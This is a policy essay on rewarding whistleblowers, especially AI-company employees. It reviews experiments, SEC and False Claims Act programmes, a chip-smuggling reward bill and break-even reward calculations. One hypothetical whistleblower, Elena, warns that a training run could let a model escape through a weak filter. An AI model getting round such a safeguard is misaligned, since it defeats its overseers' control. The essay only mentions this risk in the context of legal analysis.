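Researchers rarely learn about real wrongdoing that nobody reported, but in a laboratory they can see all of it. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, published in *Management Science* in 2020, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) recruited 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some played members of the public, and the rest formed firms of one manager and two employees. Members of each firm first worked on puzzles together to build some loyalty.

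A manager could then break the law to increase the firm's earnings. This also benefited the employees, but at the expense of every member of the public. Each employee had to say whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, a net gain of $2.50.

The economists varied two other things. In some sessions, members of the public could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. In some, they also knew how much the manager's lawbreaking cost them. The published percentages and group sizes imply these results:

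| Employees willing to report | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 3 of 14 (21%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| No reward, faces | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Reward, no faces | 17 of 28 (61%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Reward, faces | 5 of 16 (31%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Across all conditions, 45% of employees were willing to report with a reward and 19% without one. When there was a reward, the possibility of public judgement made employees more willing to report if the public knew about the harm and less willing if it did not. Butler and colleagues conclude that governments should reward whistleblowers and hide their identities when the public would not understand the damage.

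The large increase found elsewhere did not appear when the public knew about the harm but could not send faces. In that condition, 19% of employees would report with a reward and 25% without one. The difference is one person, so it is not evidence that money deterred anyone. This condition may be the most like a confidential tip about an obvious danger. Butler and colleagues suggest that the money displaced a strong moral motive employees already had, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

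Rewards also mostly worked in other experiments. In one by Schmolke and Utikal, described by Butler and colleagues, a player could gain at other players' expense and a bystander could report it. The experiment compared rewards for reporting with fines for staying silent, and even modest rewards made reports more likely. In an experiment on tax evasion, Breuer found that rewards had a strong effect, with little sign that money weakened other motives. Abbink and Wu found that rewards and amnesty together strongly deterred bribery between strangers, but did much less when the same company and official dealt with each other repeatedly, which is much closer to the situation of people who work together for years.

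Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, warn that it is hard to reproduce whistleblowing in a valid experiment. The students in Santa Barbara risked a few dollars in a session that lasted about an hour. They also said what they would do before they knew whether their manager had broken the law, and only three of the 72 firms ended up with an actual report. The results are useful for comparing one condition with another, but they can't be used to estimate how many employees would risk a career for $5 million.

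### What British regulators said in 2014

The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise British finance, advised a parliamentary committee against rewards in 2014. Butler and colleagues quote the regulators as writing that there was "no empirical evidence of incentives leading to an increase in the number or quality" of reports to regulators, and call this incorrect.

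Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) answer more generally in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* that even important institutions have made claims about rewards that lack evidence or contradict independent research. In a separate survey, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, they describe the evidence as "rather encouraging". Spagnolo also helped run the Santa Barbara experiment, so he is not a neutral judge of the field.

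The regulators' claim was closer to the truth when they made it than it would be now. Dyck and colleagues had already published their comparison, but the studies of appeals-court rulings and of students in Santa Barbara came later. Several reasonable objections to paying whistleblowers remain, and the evidence answers some much better than others.

### False reports

Critics fear that rewards will tempt disgruntled employees to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) took this concern seriously in an early version of their paper, noting that only about 30% of the suits had settled. Many of the other 70% may have been honest, since a case can fail because the evidence is weak or the money is gone, but they all took up somebody's time. A programme may also have to sort through a great many tips, like those from the two people who flooded the SEC.

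Larger rewards could still make this problem worse, and the three rulings are the best test of whether they do. The share of suits that settled rose after the rulings, contrary to the critics' prediction. An award also comes only after a successful case, so a liar would have to fool investigators to collect one.

Some critics make the same objection to anti-retaliation laws. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might make a report so that the firing looks like retaliation. In principle, protection may be more open to abuse than rewards, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief to be protected, while an award requires the report to succeed. A legislature therefore can't avoid false reports simply by choosing protection over payment.

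The Santa Barbara experiment provides no evidence on false accusations, because employees could report a manager only if the manager had really broken the law.

### Going straight to the government

Employers worry that a reward gives staff a reason not to report problems internally, and a company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can. In the suits that Dey and colleagues studied, about 54% of employees said they had reported internally before suing. This share did not change significantly after the rulings raised the possible awards. Plausible effects range from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3.

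The employees who went straight to the authorities did not bring worse cases, either. About 30% of their suits settled, compared with 25% of the suits by people who had told the company first. Most of those who bypassed the company didn't say why, but the ones who gave a reason mainly mentioned fear of retaliation. In the 2019 version of the paper, Dey and colleagues found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

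Some companies also make it difficult to report internally. Dey and colleagues cite research by Soltes, who checked the whistleblower hotlines of 250 companies and found obstacles at 20% of them, such as a wrong telephone number or a broken website. An employee who cannot get through may have an honest reason to call a lawyer.

These figures, however, leave out the cases in which internal reporting worked best, because a company that solves a problem after an internal complaint usually isn't sued. Beri and Baker found that half of the people in their 30 cases made their first report inside the organisation, while more than 80% made their last one outside it. Few of them could have claimed a reward. People seem to go outside mainly because nobody inside acts, and the SEC's 120-day rule lets them report to the company first without losing their place in line for a reward.

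### Waiting for a larger sanction

If an award is a share of the sanction, a whistleblower can earn more by letting the wrongdoing continue. Suppose the scanner company that employs Priya overcharges veterans' hospitals by $1 million a month. Because the company owes triple the overcharge, each month of delay adds $3 million to the sanction and, at a 20% share, $600,000 to her award.

Under the first-to-file rule, normally only the first person to sue gets anything, so a whistleblower who waits risks losing the whole award to a colleague. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else will sue first, she still does better on average by waiting about nine months. If the chance is 25%, that falls to about three months. If nobody else knows about the fraud, the rule gives her no reason to hurry.

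Programmes whose awards grow with the damage can reduce the temptation to delay a report, but not remove it. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, although it first has to find out when the whistleblower learned of the wrongdoing. A fixed payment does not grow with the damage, so it gives nobody a reason to wait.

None of the field studies or experiments above measured whether people wait in order to earn more. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's cases, the first report came within a year of discovering the problem. That is reassuring about whistleblowers in general, but it is weak evidence about people who could increase an award by waiting. The risk ought to worry a legislature designing rewards for AI more than it worries the SEC, because nobody can take back a model that thieves have copied, whereas the government can recover an overcharge later.

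### When payment puts people off

The objection to rewards with the most evidence is that they crowd out people's other motives for reporting. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues turned up for work. He offered money to some of them at random, and told some what penalties an absent colleague might face. Among employees who knew about the penalties, 15% reported somebody when offered nothing. Fewer did when offered money, because people disliked being paid to harm others.

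In this field experiment, people reported on their actual colleagues, which makes it more convincing than a game between students. However, the wrongdoing was minor, and the people who would suffer were ordinary co-workers. Employees may feel differently about reporting an executive who has hidden a danger to the public. But a report that lowers an AI company's value would also hurt colleagues whose savings are in its shares, so an employee might still have the scruple that Fiorin describes.

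*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) also describes an experiment in which a reward could discourage reporting in certain contexts. This seems likely when a report would earn nothing. The American tax authority's reward programme, for example, requires a dispute of at least $2 million (ASIS International, 2018). An accountant who finds $1.5 million of unpaid tax might have reported it without hesitation if nobody had mentioned money. Once she thinks of reporting as something the government pays for, she may see a case that doesn't qualify as too small to matter.

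If that is right, rewards for reporting breaches of AI law could make employees less inclined to warn about dangers that aren't illegal. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be worth doing so before a legislature creates such a programme.

Other evidence is more favourable to payment. In Santa Barbara, the chance of public disapproval did not make the reward less effective. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%, so some people had both.

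The form of the payment may also matter. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others and leave the whistleblower worse off than cash would. Both made people more likely to report, and prosocial rewards motivated them no less than cash. They found weak evidence that prosocial rewards work by making whistleblowing seem more moral. They studied company programmes, and a gift to charity would not replace a dismissed researcher's income. Still, their finding suggests that people care what accepting a payment implies about them.

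A payment presented as compensation might avoid some of the discomfort for the same reason. Someone who would be ashamed to collect a bounty might readily accept compensation for two years' lost salary. The increase in safety complaints after unemployment benefits rose is consistent with this, but an experiment that offered people the same sum either as a bounty or as compensation would be much better evidence.

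### Does payment make a whistleblower less believable?

A company can try to discredit a paid whistleblower by saying she spoke up for the money. How much this hurts her probably depends on the audience and on what she reported.

Among these studies, only the one from Santa Barbara directly tests how the public reacts to rewards. Students acting as members of the public did not judge whistleblowers more harshly for taking a reward, and were more likely to send them approving messages. Butler and colleagues suggest that people take an official reward as a sign that society wants whistleblowing. But the students only had to click on a smiling face, and gave up nothing by doing so, which is quite different from reading a newspaper and deciding whether to believe an accusation against a famous company.

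Attitudes may also differ between countries. According to Whistleblower Network News, Nyreröd traces European suspicion of paid reporting partly to the Nazi and Soviet dictatorships, which relied on citizens to inform on one another. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that Europeans would believe a particular paid whistleblower less than an unpaid one.

It is harder to tell how employers view whistleblowers who seek rewards. Everyone in Dey and colleagues' sample had sued under a law that offers an award, and recruiters could have learned this from public court papers. More than half still moved to a job at least as good as their old one, which suggests that seeking a reward need not end a career. The study can't rule out lesser harm, because it did not compare these people with whistleblowers who had sought no reward. Most people in the sample also received no award, and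 a recruiter might react differently to someone who had publicly collected $5 million.

Colleagues may be wary of someone who reports wrongdoing, whether or not that person is paid. The groups in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment shunned people who had reported lies, and loyalty seems enough to explain this. A reward could add resentment, particularly if the report costs the rest of the team their bonuses. This is an assumption that researchers could test by repeating the experiment and paying only some of the people who report.

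In court, the other side's lawyers can ask a whistleblower how much she stands to gain. None of these studies measured whether judges or jurors then believe her less. The rise in settlements after the three rulings is some indirect evidence that large awards do not make witnesses worthless, since companies would otherwise have less reason to settle. But when a case settles, no jury has to decide whom to believe. The problem would also remain without rewards, because an employee who sues over her dismissal is asking for money too and so has a reason to exaggerate.

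A whistleblower's motive matters less when she has documents. If Hannah sends an authority the raw results of her tests, an investigator can count the successful attacks without having to trust her. But Elena's warning depends on her judgement that a model will get round a filter. If she stood to receive several million dollars, the company could suggest that the money had influenced her judgement, and an official might find it hard to decide whether to believe her. Many warnings about future AI systems also depend on judgement, which makes them easier to discredit.

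Jacob Coxon made a related point when he said that giving up his Anthropic shares made him more believable. After that sacrifice, a large award would give people a new reason to question his motives. But he could have reported to an official without applying for an award. At the SEC, someone who cares more about being seen as disinterested than about the money can let the application deadline pass.

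## Can an AI employee be paid for a report today?

An AI employee can earn an award for reporting a safety problem only if it also involves another offence, usually fraud, because no American programme rewards reports about AI safety as such. But frontier developers raise large sums from investors, sell to the government and depend on chips that American law stops them sending to some countries. An employee who can link a safety problem to fraud against investors or the government, or to a breach of export controls, may qualify for an award under an existing programme.

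### Misleading investors

The SEC can punish a developer for defrauding investors whether or not its shares are listed. It would normally have to show that the company told investors something false or misleading, that a reasonable investor would have cared, and that the company knew the statement was false or misleading or was careless about it. A whistleblower doesn't have to prove all of this herself, but a tip that covers only the first point may not lead to enforcement.

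Safety researchers can often show that a claim is false, but they may struggle to show that investors relied on it, because they rarely see what the finance team presented to, say, a pension fund. The claim also has to be specific enough to disprove. A statement that a model failed 97 of 100 attempted attacks is easy to check, but a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague. Even a false number might not count if investors would have bought the shares anyway. The case would be much stronger if a large customer had made its order conditional on the test.

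The SEC has already punished companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, which the SEC said was false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither case could have earned a whistleblower an SEC award, because the sanctions were far below the $1 million threshold.

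A larger case involved Nate, a private company with a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases, but according to prosecutors, workers overseas did it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. By the time he was charged, Nate had run out of money and its investors had lost nearly everything, so even a whistleblower awarded 30% of what the SEC collected might have received little.

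No award is publicly known in any of these cases. When the SEC publishes an award, it removes details that would identify the case, so a payment in a larger case could stay secret. All three involved AI that was less capable than advertised. A frontier developer that hid how dangerous its model was would be making roughly the opposite claim, and the SEC does not appear to have brought a case like that yet.

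Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another possible route. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is important to investors, according to a September 2026 explainer carried by CNA. If one of Anthropic's models broke into another company's computers and Anthropic wrongly kept this from its shareholders, an employee could report the disclosure violation to the SEC. OpenAI, which is still private, does not have that duty to disclose.

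The SEC's tighter rules for compliance and audit staff might apply to someone whose job is to check that a developer follows its safety framework. They probably would not cover a researcher who invents new tests, but they might cover the person who signs off on the results. That person should get advice before applying for an award.

### Selling a model to the government

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer lies to get paid under such a contract, an employee can bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. She must show that the company asked for federal money, that the request was false or rested on a false statement, and that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it. She must also show that the falsehood was important to the government's decision to pay, and the suit can fail on this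 point if officials knew about the problem and kept paying.

The best precedent for AI is a suit over gene-sequencing machines. In July 2025 their maker, Illumina, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software while claiming that the software met security standards. A former manager had brought the suit and received $1.9 million. The government contended that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A whistleblower could bring a very similar suit against a developer that misrepresented its model's resistance to hackers, without waiting for an attack.

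But judges expect a fraud complaint to give details, such as who made the false statement and when. A researcher who knows only that a test went badly would also need to find out what the sales team told the agency. Copying contracts she doesn't need for her job could give the company grounds to dismiss her.

The contract price matters too, because the company pays triple the government's loss. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, and triple a loss of $1 is $3. The company would also owe a fixed penalty for each false claim, but a whistleblower's share of those penalties might not cover even minor legal expenses.

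The Justice Department's new payments of $10,000 to $30,000 might also apply. They cover fraud against programmes including those of the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). It is unclear whether an ordinary contract for AI software counts as one of these programmes. The Justice Department normally pays nothing to people who took part in the fraud, but it can make an exception for those who were "plainly among the least culpable", which might help a junior employee who typed up a false safety report on a manager's orders.

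An employee who reported a $100 million fraud should expect at most $30,000 from this programme. President Trump has described the payment as an uncapped "1% commission" on the fraud a tip uncovers, which would be $1 million in this case, but the published terms contain no percentage, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026).

### Other offences that happen to involve AI

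Some AI companies may break laws that have nothing to do with safety. A developer could overstate its research spending to reduce its tax bill, or sell landlords software that helps them fix rents. The tax authority and the Antitrust Division reward reports of these offences in any industry, and an AI employee would have to show the same things as anyone else.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division has a broader programme for corporate crime. It can pay up to 30% of the first $100 million of net forfeited proceeds, which is money or property the government takes because it came from a crime or was used in one. If prosecutors fine a company but it forfeits nothing, the programme pays no award.

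The most obvious gap is at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which has no reward programme. CNA reports that the FTC could pursue a company that concealed known security weaknesses in its AI systems or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards, much like the company in Hannah's original complaint. The FTC would pay her nothing for reporting a false safety report that misled only the public, but the SEC might pay her millions if the same figure appeared in a document for investors.

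### Contracts that discourage tips

A reward is of little use to employees who believe they have signed away the right to claim it. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose.

A company can break the rule without enforcing the contract. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because staff interviewed in internal investigations had to sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting to it.

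The rule also covers contracts that let an employee submit a tip but make them give up any award for it. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements with such terms. In 2024 seven public companies paid a total of more than $3 million over similar waivers. The SEC objects to these waivers because an employee who expects no money has less reason to risk reporting.

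In July 2024 whistleblowers at OpenAI asked the SEC to investigate the company under this rule. The law firm that represented them, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarises the complaint in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The whistleblowers alleged that the company's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, and had to waive the compensation that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

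If the agreements contained those terms, the complaint looks strong. The waiver resembles Monolith's, and Monolith was also a private company. Altman's defence that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares would be weak, because KBR had not enforced its statement either.

The SEC's response to the complaint is not publicly known. The agency normally announces fines, and none against OpenAI over these agreements has come to light, but it can also investigate for years or drop a case without telling the public. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem in its agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto argues that the fear they created is still part of the company's culture, although a firm that represents whistleblowers is likely to take that view.

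The complainants might have qualified for an award if the SEC had collected more than $1 million. Fines under this rule are usually smaller, with a few exceptions such as the $18 million that J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid in 2024.

Rule 21F-17 does not help much with safety concerns, because it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A contract that barred an employee from telling another agency about a dangerous but lawful model would not violate the rule.

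### A bill that would pay for tips about chips

The bill closest to an AI reward programme concerns chip smuggling. American export controls forbid companies to send the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries without a licence. Smugglers evade the controls by selling through intermediaries in other countries. At least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each, according to reports cited in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

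The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces these controls, is badly placed to catch violations. *Issue Brief*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls the bureau's ability to enforce them "seriously lacking". A clerk at a freight company may notice that crates labelled for Malaysia are going on to Shenzhen long before an official does.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the Commerce Department could pay 10–30% of the fine it collects to someone whose original information led to that fine. People who are not American citizens could claim, which is important because much of the smuggling happens abroad. They could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the department might require their names before paying. It would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to update the whistleblower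 at least every 90 days. (Warner's office gives 30.)

The rewards could be large, because the department can already fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, in instalments over five years, for selling to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the bill, a whistleblower could have received $30–90 million, presumably also in instalments.

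The awards would come from a fund of fines from cases that whistleblowers had started. After paying awards, the department could spend the rest on enforcing export controls, according to the Senate's text as reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Anything still unspent would go to the Treasury. IAPS thinks the programme would probably pay for itself.

Under the Senate's text, the programme is supposed to reward tips that lead to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but the section on awards mentions only fines. If agents seized a container of chips and nobody paid a fine, the whistleblower might get nothing. People who learn of a violation through certain compliance and audit roles must usually report it internally and wait 120 days before going to the government. They can go straight to the government to prevent "significant financial harm", but that wording fits fraud much better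 than a shipment of chips to a foreign army.

The bill would also forbid retaliation. Employees could sue in federal court without first complaining to the Labor Department, and could win reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. An employee fired after complaining only to her manager might therefore have no claim, even though the bill elsewhere lists reports to an employer as protected.

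*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026) proposes a House version that would fix this. It expressly protects people who have reported only to their employer. It also forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the Commerce Department, much as Rule 21F-17 does for the SEC. Kean's version requires the department to pay whistleblowers, but only if the fine is more than $1 million, whereas the Senate's merely allows it to pay. A whistleblower with evidence of a large violation would therefore prefer Kean's version, but one whose report led to an $800,000 fine might do better under the Senate's.

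### Will the chip bill become law?

A House committee approved a version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version without opposition on 20 May, and it reached the House the next day. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no later action on the Senate bill. In June, Kean offered his text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

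By early December the whistleblower programme had still not become law. Congress was close to finishing the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders had agreed to include three other measures on chips, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. She does not mention the whistleblower programme, and it is not among the four chip bills that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists as candidates for inclusion. Negotiators could still have added it, but if they did not, it will lapse with this Congress on 3 January 2027.

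A later Congress may well revive it. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to investigate chip exports. They are interested partly because of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that Commerce agents spent months investigating for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A transfer like that could greatly reduce a whistleblower's award under the Senate's bill, which would pay awards only for fines under the export control law. Kean's version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to pay for related cases brought by other agencies.

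Even if the bill passes, most people who work on AI safety will have nothing to report under it. It would mainly help staff of chip makers, server companies, shippers and data centres. But the bill would cover a growing set of rules. In November the Commerce Department put limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres to Chinese developers. If the department issued that rule under the same export control law, an employee of a cloud company could claim a reward for reporting a customer who broke it.

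A separate bill would create a similar programme at the State Department for violations of defence export controls, with awards of 10–30% of civil penalties, according to Congress.wiki. That could matter to someone whose employer exported AI built for weapons.

### No share of AI safety penalties

No American AI safety law in force, and no pending federal or state AI bill, is known to offer whistleblowers a share of the penalties collected under it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation but pay no awards. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto explain that Congress usually adds awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI.

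The federal bills that would create new duties for developers could lead to penalties that the government could share with whistleblowers. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits, among other things, but the changes that Lau and colleagues describe do not include an award. CNA mentions a Senate proposal for a "duty of care" that would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Either bill would give employees more violations to report, and a later amendment could add an award.

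California already has penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. If the state copied the SEC's percentages, it would pay a whistleblower at most $300,000 for a single violation. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower would get nothing for a single violation.

### Three reports, three results

Suppose Hannah's employer, a private company, is raising money. Its document for investors gives the false figure of 3 successful attacks in 100, next to a claim that banks can safely use the model. Hannah has the raw results and the email in which she told her manager the real figure was 31. She could earn an SEC award under current law. Her evidence shows that the statement was false and that somebody at the company knew, and the claim about banks helps show why investors would care. She would still depend on the SEC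 taking the case and collecting more than $1 million, so she would get nothing if the company paid what Delphia paid.

Farid works in Malaysia for an American company that builds AI servers. He sees that a customer has bought $30 million of servers for an office with six desks, and that engineers in Shenzhen are sending the requests for technical help. His managers know and keep selling. He tells the Commerce Department, which fines the company $40 million. No programme at the department would pay him today. Under the Senate's bill he could receive $4–12 million.

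The Justice Department's corporate programme could pay Farid under current law if prosecutors brought a criminal case and forfeited the proceeds. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists that programme among the options for people who know about illegal exports. But the department would decide whether to pay, and when Farid reports, he can't know whether the case will end in a forfeiture or an ordinary fine. He also can't rely on the bill to save his job, because American employment laws often don't protect people who work abroad.

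Elena's report, about the training run that could let a model escape through a weak filter, may be the most important of the three. It would earn nothing under present law or any of these bills, because the company has broken no rule. She could qualify only if the company had also lied about the filter to its investors or a government customer, and she would then have to prove both the lie and the danger. A company that told them nothing about the filter would be much harder to catch. CNA notes that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

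## How large would a reward have to be to cover the loss of an AI career?

Hannah could claim an SEC award if her company gave investors the false figure, but the award might be far smaller than the pay and shares she stands to lose. We can calculate the break-even sanction, the smallest sanction at which her expected award covers her expected loss.

### The break-even sanction

Suppose that retaliation would cost Hannah an amount L, and that reporting makes retaliation more likely by q. Her expected loss is then qL. On the other side, she has a chance p of receiving a share a of the sanction S. She pays a fraction f of any award to her lawyer and a fraction t of the rest in tax. A final factor, d, allows for the wait, because money in five years' time is worth less than money now. She breaks even when

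p · a · S · (1 − f) · (1 − t) · d = qL

which rearranges to

S = qL / [p · a · (1 − f) · (1 − t) · d]

Every value in the next table is an assumption, and some are little better than guesses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Added chance of retaliation | 0.6 | About the rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's cases |
| L | Loss after tax if it happens | $4 million | $3 million of unvested shares and $1 million of pay |
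| p | Chance of an award | 0.1 | Below the 18.5% of qui tam suits that settled, far above the SEC's one award per 300 tips |
| a | Share of the sanction | 0.2 | Middle of the usual 10–30% |
| f | Lawyer's share | 0.35 | Lawyers commonly take a third or more |
| t | Tax rate | 0.4 | Rough rate for a large award |
| d | Discount for delay | 0.784 | Five years at 5% a year |

Hannah's expected loss is 60% of $4 million, or $2.4 million. Because she has a one-in-ten chance of an award, the award would have to be worth $24 million in today's money to cover that loss. Adjusting for the five-year wait raises the figure to about $31 million. Tax then raises it to $51 million, and the lawyer's share raises it to $79 million. If the award is a fifth of the sanction, the company has to pay about $393 million.

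That is more than the $300 million Seagate agreed to pay over its sales to Huawei. The SEC has made awards larger than $79 million, but its largest in fiscal year 2026, up to August, was $50 million.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|
| None | $393 million |
| Protection cuts the added chance of retaliation to 0.2 | $131 million |
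| The chance of an award is 50% | $79 million |
| The chance of an award is 1 in 300 | $11.8 billion |
| She receives 30% of the sanction | $262 million |
| She receives the award at once | $308 million |
| She loses only two years' pay, at $557,000 a year before tax | $66 million |

The chance of an award matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. Someone with the raw test results and an incriminating email has much better odds than the average SEC tipster. But even good evidence leads to an award only if an agency acts on it. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes reduced enforcement by both the SEC and the Justice Department, although both agencies still prioritize conduct involving AI.

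A 60% chance of retaliation is probably too pessimistic when the loss is a whole career, since only a quarter to a third of whistleblowers seem to lose their jobs. A 30% chance would halve the break-even sanction to $196 million. But Hannah is easier to identify than most whistleblowers, so her risk may be higher.

The $557,000 is the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic, according to self-reported data cited by Ganz and Koch. A few researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. For someone who lost $60 million after tax, the break-even sanction would be nearly $6 billion.

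SB 53 pays no awards. If it paid 20% of its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, Hannah's expected award from one violation would be about $6,100, while her expected loss is $2.4 million. Even if she were certain to win, she would keep only $78,000 after legal fees and tax. A law that let a regulator fine a company 2% of its revenue would be more useful to her, since the fine would be $400 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

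### Caution and conscience

Few people would accept a 60% chance of losing $4 million in return for a 10% chance of gaining $24 million, although the expected loss and gain are equal. Economists often model this caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth does them the same amount of good. Suppose Hannah's wealth, including everything she expects to earn, is $10 million, and her chance of an award doesn't depend on whether the company retaliates. Under this model, the break-even sanction rises from $393 million to about $2.5 billion. If her wealth were $6 million, so that retaliation would cost her two-thirds of it, the break-even sanction would be about $37 billion.

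These numbers are too sensitive to the assumptions to take literally, but they show that a small chance of a huge award is a poor way to compensate someone for a likely loss. A government could help a cautious person more by making the loss smaller or the payment more certain.

Moral motives, by contrast, reduce the reward needed. If Hannah would give up an amount M to report the truth, the reward only has to cover qL − M. If M is $1 million, the break-even sanction falls to $229 million, and if M is $2.4 million, she needs no reward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was ready to lose most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI, must have put a high value on speaking freely.

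Protection and conscience can reinforce each other. If the added chance of retaliation is 0.2, Hannah's expected loss is $800,000, so with M at $1 million she would report without any reward. If the added chance were 0.6, she would keep quiet without one.

Crowding out would reduce M, so a small reward could leave her with less reason to report than no reward would. If the offer of money made reporting feel even 1% less worthwhile to her, M would fall by $10,000, which is more than the $6,100 she could expect from a $1 million sanction.

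### Why the best reward rises with the cost of reporting

A break-even sum concerns one employee's choice, but a government has to decide how much to offer everyone. The legal economist Yehonatan Givati built a model to answer this question. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016), whistleblowers bear a personal cost and a reward may encourage false reports. In *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), Givati then asked how the government could deter lawbreaking with the smallest possible reward.

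Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a test result and would pay $200 million if an employee's report succeeded. Hiding the result is profitable on average only if the chance of a successful report is below 25%. Each employee who knows about the result weighs the expected reward against what they would lose by reporting, so a larger reward persuades more of them to report. If they all stand to lose more, the same reward persuades fewer of them, and the chance of a successful report may fall below 25%. The government would then have to offer a larger reward to raise it above 25% again.

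Givati suggests that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than carmaker employees near retirement, because they have more of their careers to lose. A young researcher at a frontier AI developer closely resembles the start-up employees. However, the 2016 paper describes the effect of personal cost as non-monotonic, so the best reward does not always rise with that cost. A plausible reason is that once whistleblowers become expensive enough, the money is better spent on investigators.

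The model also implies that the government might need to offer a larger reward for exposing an offence with a smaller sanction. If the sanction in the example were $60 million rather than $200 million, the chance of a successful report would have to exceed 83% to deter the company. If the sanction were only $1 million, as for one violation of SB 53, no reward could deter the company, because it would gain more from hiding the result than it would lose even if somebody always reported it.

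Givati complained in 2017 that neither the SEC nor the tax authority based its awards on the factors in his model. That is slightly unfair to the SEC, which can consider hardship within its 30% limit.

### Limits on very large rewards

Beri and Baker argue that a reward must always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and its employee could profit by colluding. Suppose the fine for an offence is $1 million and the reward is $3 million. The two could agree to commit the offence, let the employee report it, pay the fine and divide the remaining $2 million. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions would be unlikely to do this, but a small company might. So a programme cannot pay Hannah $4 million for her lost career when the only sanction is $1 million.

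The risk of false reports also limits the use of rewards. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino agree with Givati that a severe risk of retaliation calls for larger rewards, but argue that it also calls for tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. They warn that rewards won't work where courts are too inaccurate. This is a problem for AI because a court can check whether a company published the figure 3 instead of 31, but may struggle to decide whether a new model is dangerous. An honest researcher might fear a penalty for a warning that turned out to be wrong.

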